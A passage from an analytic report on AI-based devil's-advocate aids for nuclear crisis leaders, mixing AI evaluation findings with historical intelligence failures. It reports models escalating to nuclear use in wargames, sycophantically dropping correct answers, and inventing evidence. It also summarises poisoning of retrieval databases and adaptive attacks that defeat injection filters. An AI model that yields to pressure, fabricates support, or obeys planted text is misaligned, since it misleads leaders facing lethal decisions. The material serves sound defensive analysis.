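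The games themselves could also be the cause. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a simulated border crisis in which the models set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The models avoided war even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, but nuclear use followed when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version, and they propose a few hundred more with a single model to separate the effect of the goal from that of the menu of moves. Until those runs are done, a staff that wants a list of ways a plan could fail should at least avoid telling a model to "win."

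Newer models have since replaced all three of Payne's and may behave differently. A broader test from August 2026 also had milder results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, as multiple-choice questions. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, though threats of nuclear use ranged from 8% to 22%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Payne's, which count a whole game as nuclear use if any of its many decisions is a nuclear strike. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison.

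Its results on consistency matter more for an aid that challenges leaders. The models answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding two sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike, increased nuclear choices by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models. Language may matter too. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

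Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question and shuffling the options. A crisis staff could do the same and show the leader how much the answers vary. This would reveal unstable answers, but it would not catch a model that is consistently wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

### Objections that collapse or have no basis

A program meant to challenge a leader can fail through sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user or give way when contradicted. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to suit the user in 58% of cases. Many of those changes corrected a mistake, but in about 15% of all cases the model moved to a wrong answer. Newer models might hold out longer. Still, a leader who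 replies "I've dealt with these people for ten years" has given no evidence about the launchers, so the program should not withdraw its objection.

An aid ordered never to concede would keep objecting even when the leader is right. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more readily when it arrived as the next message in a conversation than when they compared both arguments side by side. A better remedy could be for the aid to send its objection and the leader's reply to a fresh copy of the model, without saying who wrote which. The finding supports this design, but the experiment used ordinary questions and did not involve anyone of high rank.

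Generic objections are harder to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, which suggests that a second model may produce the same bland warning as the first. Staff could check whether an objection is generic by showing it to a reader with three different plans and asking which plan it is about. If the reader can't tell, the program should discard the objection. This check would take little effort, but it has not been tested.

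Invented evidence is more dangerous, because it makes an objection look specific. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on short factual questions. The older model almost never declined to answer, and was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. The newer one declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Permission to decline therefore removed most of the errors but very few of the correct answers. A devil's advocate ordered to object every time is in the older model's position, which is another reason to let it report that it found no good objection.

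A challenger can make false or unsupported claims even when it links each one to a report. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools that retrieve and cite documents, and found that the tools still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. A staff member therefore has to open each report and check that it contains the claim.

### Several critics with the same mistakes

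Consulting several models can compensate for the faults of any one of them only if the models make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size with a correlation of *r*, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

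*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and ten such models are worth about 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. A leader who hears that "three separate systems" doubt the adversary will attack has heard little more than one opinion.

It is unclear whether choosing models from different families helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or underlying design, and when they are more accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. The three models behind the 0.77 already came from three different companies.

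Running one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. In the estimation tests, each model's answers scattered independently around its own average, so repetition reduced the scatter but didn't correct the model's underlying error. The 20 premortem accounts suggested earlier would have the same weakness.

Taking a vote among models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

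That last figure is more useful to a challenging aid than to a recommendation engine, which has to settle on one answer and often discards the right one when it does so by voting. An aid can display an answer that only one model gave, much as it should keep a cause of failure that only one specialist named. The leader or staff would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and the test did not measure whether people can. A human analyst who writes down a view before seeing any of the machine's output is probably a more reliable source of independent error.

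### An adversary who knows about the aid

All these faults can occur by accident, but an adversary could also exploit them. In the missile case, the aid's strongest objection to an alert is that the warhead storage sites are quiet. An adversary that learns this can keep the sites quiet while it prepares to fire, by loading the warheads earlier or moving them under cover. An adversary that wants to look more dangerous can send out empty warhead trucks for satellites to photograph.

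In the earlier calculation, a negative result from the satellite check lowered the probability of a first strike from 9% to about 1%, assuming that the check misses one real preparation in ten. If the adversary can also hide half of the preparations that the check would otherwise have caught, the check misses 55% of all real preparations. The same negative result lowers the probability only to about 6%. A program that still uses the 10% miss rate will give the leader an estimate that is too low.

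A foreign government could also mislead the aid by planting false text in the material it reads. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that search a database before answering. They added five false texts per targeted question to a database of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. A foreign government would find it harder to add text to an intelligence database than to a public website. But intelligence agencies deliberately record its broadcasts, radio messages and troop movements, so some of what it wants the aid to read will reach the database without a break-in.

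League and Dawson suggest that knowing which models an adversary uses could help a government predict the adversary's decisions. An adversary that knows which model the government's crisis aid uses could also manipulate the aid. If the aid runs on a commercial model, foreign intelligence officers can rent that model, feed it invented reports about their own launchers and see which reports produce the objection they want.

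Filters against malicious text offer limited protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, by adapting each attack to the defence. The other remedies have been tested less. A staff can keep its list of warning signs secret, change it often, and ask how much effort or sacrifice the adversary would have needed to fake each important report. Moving a few trucks takes little effort, while keeping submarines in port during a war means giving up some of their protection.

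A staff could also give a red team a copy of the aid and have the team try to suppress a true warning, using only evidence the adversary could produce. The staff could then require a second source for the reports that changed the aid's objections most.

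## Whether leaders heed a challenge under rank and time pressure

A sound objection doesn't help if the leader ignores it. Most of the evidence on when leaders ignore objections comes from government history, because very few experiments have tested people with real authority over a nuclear decision.

### A simulated crisis with warnings about bias

The European Leadership Network, a group of serving and former European leaders, ran a workshop that came close to testing a challenging aid. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe how groups of former military advisers, analysts, behavioural scientists and technology developers played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times:

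1. In the first round, the groups had intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussion.
2. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption.
3. The third round kept the disruption and added warnings. Before a group deliberated, the software flagged points where bias could enter, but it recommended nothing.

The simulation also included an AI tool that produced predictions and threat warnings. When its output matched what a group expected, the group took it as confirmation. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. When the output contradicted the group's view, people were more likely to set it aside than to explore it. Pogrebna and Paul call this selective trust. Few groups could identify a point when someone would ask what the model assumed or how they would detect an error in it. Participants thought that people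 who were unsure of themselves might instead rely on the tool too much.

Rank mattered even in these informal groups, where people who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise tended to gain authority. Many groups argued freely, but participants agreed that reopening a provisional consensus was socially difficult. This is another reason to deliver a challenge before the leader has announced a view.

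Participants also tended to see their own side's mobilisation as a deterrent and the same step by the adversary as aggression. They often kept this view even after discussing how symmetrical the two sides' behaviour was. A general warning about bias may therefore have little effect. In the missile case, a leader could agree that governments often misjudge how their alerts look to others and still raise the alert level, believing that this alert is obviously defensive.

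The workshop cannot show whether the warnings worked. The participants were not leaders. All the groups played the rounds in the same order and had already been through the crisis twice when the warnings appeared, so practice could explain any improvement. Pogrebna and Paul give no measured comparison between the rounds, and much of their material is what participants thought real leaders would do. The finding about selective trust also concerns AI output in general, not the bias warnings specifically. It is consistent with the South Korean experiments, in which senior members ignored a machine advocate.

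### What threat and haste do to decisions

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that people and organisations under threat take in less information and fall back on familiar responses, while control passes to fewer people at the top. If this theory of *threat rigidity* is right, a crisis makes a leader less open when objections matter most. The three researchers based the theory on earlier studies and did not test it themselves. They thought rigidity could help when the danger is familiar, because the practised response is then probably right. That may apply to an officer checking a sensor alarm, but it is unlikely to apply to a leader in a first nuclear crisis.

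Later tests support the claim about information better than the claim about control. In a 1985 study of groups playing a long management game, Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly found that threat reduced the information the groups used but did not concentrate control among fewer people. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas tested US Navy personnel in 1991 and found that stress made them more receptive to what a partner told them, whether they held the higher or the lower status. This suggests that leaders under stress may listen to a challenge, although a laboratory task puts much less at stake than a war does.

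Time pressure seems to be a more consistent problem. Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found in 1983 that people in a hurry relied more on their first impressions, but less so when they expected others to evaluate their judgement. In a 1991 study by Kruglanski and Donna Webster, groups of Israeli scouts choosing a site for a work camp judged a dissenter more harshly when the dissent came close to the deadline. In the missile case, an adviser's objection may therefore get a fairer hearing at 14:30 than at 16:55, five minutes before the decision.

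Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions in which the probabilities appeared either as numbers or as words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information. A challenge might therefore lead to more checking if it gives the chance of a first strike as 9% rather than "unlikely". But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who estimated badly. The experiments did not test how to deliver an objection, and none took place during a real crisis.

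### The CIA's search for an official critic

On 6 October 1973, the day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the CIA judged in its daily bulletin that neither side seemed intent on war and that an attack would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. Later in October, William Colby, who had become the agency's director about a month before the attack, told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the failure lay in analysis and that the agencies needed an "automatic challenge" to their consensus. Staff predicted in a memo that everyone would want such a mechanism but would disagree about the details.

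Colby's staff began experimenting before they had a design. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, had an aide play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham also suggested writing an artificial dissent for estimates that had passed unanimously year after year, and printing it in an annex, labelled artificial.

The full proposal came in November 1974. Its authors had mainly interviewed past and present managers of analysis, most of whom opposed a permanent critic. They had four main objections:

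- Papers for the National Security Council often had very tight deadlines.
- The role was artificial. Everyone would know that the critic was acting, and this would push the critic towards extreme positions.
- A dissent that the agencies did not believe would confuse policymakers. One official asked whether the agencies would "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it".
- Analysts should argue among themselves early, while they were still writing a paper, and a separate critic might come too late.

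The proposal's options ranged from an occasional outside challenger to a large new office. Its authors noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any real effect. This is unsurprising, since the managers were choosing how their own work would be challenged.

Later experiments on assigned dissent support the managers' complaint about artificiality, and George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national estimates, reasonably argued that majorities are sometimes wrong but not always. Richard Shryock, who led the division behind the proposal, thought the challenge should go to analysts rather than policymakers, and should come from someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all the daily reporting.

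In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, proposed to Colby, as a compromise, that officials appoint a devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important, contained clearly controversial judgements, or could do serious harm if wrong. No known record shows that Colby acted on the proposal. In September 2001, days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the CIA created a small "Red Cell" to think unconventionally. By then the agency had suffered a much worse failure, and its director wanted such a group.

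Wilson's conditions are still a sensible way to limit which decisions an aid challenges. The decision to raise the alert level in the missile case would meet all of them.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

After the same war, Israel built the kind of unit that Colby's managers had resisted. Its military intelligence service set up a control department in 1974, on the advice of an official inquiry. Al Majalla describes the department's job as checking and contradicting other branches' assessments. The unit is better known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase roughly meaning "the opposite turned out to be true."

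Israel's official view in September 2023 was that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. The head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged this view four times in one week, according to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent written notes on 21 and 26 September, and argued his case at an annual intelligence assessment on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. Hamas attacked ten days after his last warning and killed about 1,200 people.

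This account comes from a letter that the officer wrote two months after the attack, when he had good reason to show that he had been right. He says the notes went to all military and political decision-makers. His argument, as he summarises it, included no date, place or method of attack, so a general who fully accepted it would still have had to work out how to respond.

The unit had also lost much of its standing. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that it had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander than before, and had lost its relevance by October 2023. An article in The Cipher Brief says it had only a handful of staff. It is therefore hard to tell whether officials dismissed the unit's argument on its merits or because the unit had little standing.

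Junior people with more specific evidence did no better. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a non-commissioned officer in signals intelligence who warned that Hamas was practising a captured invasion plan. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." A senior commander threatened a border lookout with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". These dissenters believed their warnings and had seen the evidence themselves, but they had low rank. The official right to object did not help the head of the devil's advocate unit either.

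Hanauer and Connell argue that training in structured analytic techniques would have helped analysts resist the conventional view, but the experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) give little reason to expect that. Their case is stronger when they blame leaders who rejected warnings analysts had already given them. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) goes further and argues that leaders' political priorities explain which warnings they challenge, discount or ignore. According to Ynetnews, Israel's prime minister had told the military three months before the October 7 attack to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, and to calm the Gaza front. The military acknowledges in its own summary, quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), that Hamas also used deception to reinforce the official view.

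Ynetnews also quotes a military report that found "no systematic effort to challenge" the prevailing view. A permanent unit existed to make such challenges, but four warnings in a week, against a belief that leaders had held for years, may not amount to a systematic effort.

On the night before the Hamas invasion, officials had at least five more warning signs, including dozens of newly activated mobile phone cards in Gaza. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that they found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. Explaining signs one at a time can hide their combined weight. If each sign was twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night, five independent signs would multiply the odds of an attack by 32. But these signs may not have been independent, since an exercise could have produced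 several at once.

Commanders reportedly raised the alert level in the air and at sea but not on the ground, because they feared Hamas would notice. The leader in the missile case similarly worries about what the adversary will see. Israel's caution had very serious consequences. A battalion commander later said that one hour's warning would have let him get his soldiers out and properly equipped.

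### George Ball on Cuba and Vietnam

As under secretary of state, George Ball challenged both President Kennedy and President Johnson, and got his way with one.

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he was first inclined to bomb them. Two days later Ball told the president's advisers that a surprise attack would resemble Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took up the argument. The advisers split into groups to write the cases for an air strike and a naval blockade, then criticised each other's papers. Kennedy chose the blockade. On 21 October the general in charge of planning the air strike told him that it was not certain to destroy every missile, which gave him another reason to keep to the blockade.

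The argument about Pearl Harbor was only one influence, and nobody can say what Kennedy would have done without it. But after his advisers argued against his first preference, he moved to a less violent option, and he seems to have been right. American officials did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion.

Ball argued against bombing North Vietnam and sent Johnson a long memorandum in February 1965, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2021). In another memorandum on 1 July, quoted by ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, he told Johnson that nobody could assure him of victory, however many troops he sent. Johnson listened. On 21 July he had Ball present the case to his other advisers, and asked whether withdrawing would make the United States look like a paper tiger. A week later he announced that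 American forces in Vietnam would grow from 75,000 to 125,000.

Ball had months, high office and the president's attention, so neither time pressure nor low rank explains this result. It may be partly because his colleagues cast him as the devil's advocate. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, also recalls that other officials kept quiet to stay influential for later arguments. Ball therefore looked more isolated than he was.

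Johnson also had reasons that Ball's argument did not address. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* attributes his decision mainly to his passion for his domestic programme. If Johnson feared that losing Vietnam would wreck his domestic legislation, proving that the war was unwinnable would not settle the matter. Logevall, in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*, disagrees that outside pressure forced the decision, and argues that Johnson could expect going to war to hurt him badly at home. On either account, another argument about the battlefield was unlikely to change his mind. An aid that challenges leaders would need information about what else they are trying to protect, which few leaders would enter into a program.

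Ball had several advantages in 1962 that he lacked in 1965. Kennedy had not publicly committed himself to an air strike, and its critics had a powerful ally in his brother. They could also offer a blockade, which let the president act against the missiles without bombing them. In 1965, Ball's alternative in Vietnam was a negotiated retreat. An objection may succeed more often when a tolerable alternative is already available, so an aid that recommends nothing should still make sure the staff has written one.

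There is weaker evidence that a challenge in 1983 changed policy. Rautenbach (2025) writes in *Play to prevent* that Proud Prophet, an American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, shocked its participants and contributed to a move away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. He does not show how much it contributed. But according to the political scientist Paul Bracken, the defence secretary and the country's top military officer took part, so before any crisis began, the lesson had reached people who could act on it.

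### Why leaders ignore a challenge

These cases point to several reasons for ignoring a challenge, and the remedies differ:

- There is no time. This explains less than one might expect. Johnson had weeks, and Israel's leaders had ten days after the unit's last warning. Lack of time mattered more in the final night before the Hamas attack, and it would matter most of all in the minutes after a warning of missile launch. The remedy is to challenge earlier.
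- The challenger has no authority. The border lookouts depended on superiors who would not pass their warnings on. A senior person needs to have the duty of taking a challenge to the leader, and software needs such a person even more.
- Earlier alarms seemed false. Here the staff needs a better way of keeping score.
- The leader is already committed. Better evidence may not help Johnson's successors any more than it helped Johnson. A challenger has a better chance before the leader makes a promise, or with an alternative that lets the leader keep it.
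- The challenge is wrong. On 19 October 1962 America's military chiefs attacked the idea of a blockade and urged Kennedy to bomb Cuba. General Curtis LeMay compared the blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy heard them out and rejected their advice, and he was probably right to do so.

False alarms need some arithmetic. Suppose that the official view is that no attack is coming, and that this view is wrong once in 20 times. A critic who objects every time provides no information, so the chance of an attack stays at 5% after each objection. Now suppose that a better critic objects in 80% of the cases where the official view is wrong and in 20% of those where it is right. After this critic objects, the chance of an attack is

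(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.17.

The better critic is still wrong about five times out of six, and a leader who counts only mistakes will soon stop listening. But its objection may still be worth acting on. With the losses assumed earlier, 100 if an attack finds the country unprepared and 10 for a needless alert, the leader should raise the alert level whenever the chance of an attack is above 9%. If the loss from a needless alert is 50 because it could provoke the adversary, the threshold rises to 33%, and the sensible response to the same objection is something less visible, such as another satellite pass.

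Some apparent false alarms may also have been correct. Israeli forces reportedly changed their posture in the spring of 2023 after a warning, and no attack came. The Jerusalem Post later reported that Hamas had come close to a mass invasion three times, including in April 2023, and that Israel learned this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. Hamas may have called off the April attack because it noticed the Israeli preparations. If so, the warning was accurate but made the next one easier to dismiss. The staff should therefore record a challenge that leads to precautions and no attack as unresolved until better evidence arrives.

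### How to tell a used challenge from a ritual one

A government can circulate an objection, discuss it and file it without anyone thinking about it. It could look for four signs that people used it, shown here with the objection that the launchers may be running from air strikes:

- *Information requested.* Someone asks exactly when the launchers left, or sends a satellite over the warhead storage sites. Only questions whose answers could change the decision should count.
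- *Probabilities revised.* The leader writes down the chance of a first strike before and after reading the objection. A fall from 30% to 15% is a clear effect. An unchanged figure is harder to read, because the leader may already have taken the air strikes into account.
- *Options changed.* The staff drops, delays or alters something. It might keep the bombers where they are, or tell the adversary about the alert in advance.
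- *Reasons recorded for rejection.* "The warheads were probably on the trucks already" answers the objection. "We have considered this" would answer any objection at all.

The historical cases look quite different when judged by these signs.

| | Israel's unit, 2023 | Ball on Vietnam, 1965 | Kennedy's advisers on Cuba, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information requested | None publicly known | Johnson questioned Ball in front of the other advisers | Kennedy asked what an air strike could destroy |
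| Probabilities revised | None publicly known | Nobody recorded figures | Nobody recorded figures |
| Options changed | None publicly known | No, Johnson sent more troops | Yes, from an air strike to a blockade |
| Reasons for rejection | None publicly known | Loss of American credibility | Kennedy told the military chiefs that bombing Cuba could cost the West Berlin |

Ball's challenge was less of a ritual than Thomson's account suggests, because Johnson engaged with it and gave a reason for rejecting it. That may not have been his real reason, and any written record has this weakness. In the Israeli case, the wide circulation of the notes shows only that people received them.

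Some challenges are wrong, so a high acceptance rate is not the goal. Exercise organisers can test whether people distinguish sound objections from flawed ones by planting both. Suppose one staff acts on 60% of the sound objections and 50% of the flawed ones, while another acts on 40% and 5%. The second staff heeds fewer challenges but is much better at telling which ones are sound.

Exercises could measure selective trust in a similar way. Organisers would give the same report about quiet storage sites to players who favour the alert and players who oppose it. If those who favour it question the report's reliability far more often, they are probably judging it by its conclusion.

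Leaders also change their minds unprompted, so some groups need to play without the challenge. If 40% of groups change their option after a challenge and 30% do so without one, the challenge accounts for only 10 percentage points. The order of play should also vary. Varying it would have made the workshop's third round much more informative.

An experiment needs roughly 80 groups with the challenge and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of groups that change their option. No president will play that many games. Rautenbach recommends simplified wargames that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, and staff officers could play most of them. The leader should still join a few, because a staff that has learned to use challenges may stop doing so when the president is in the room.
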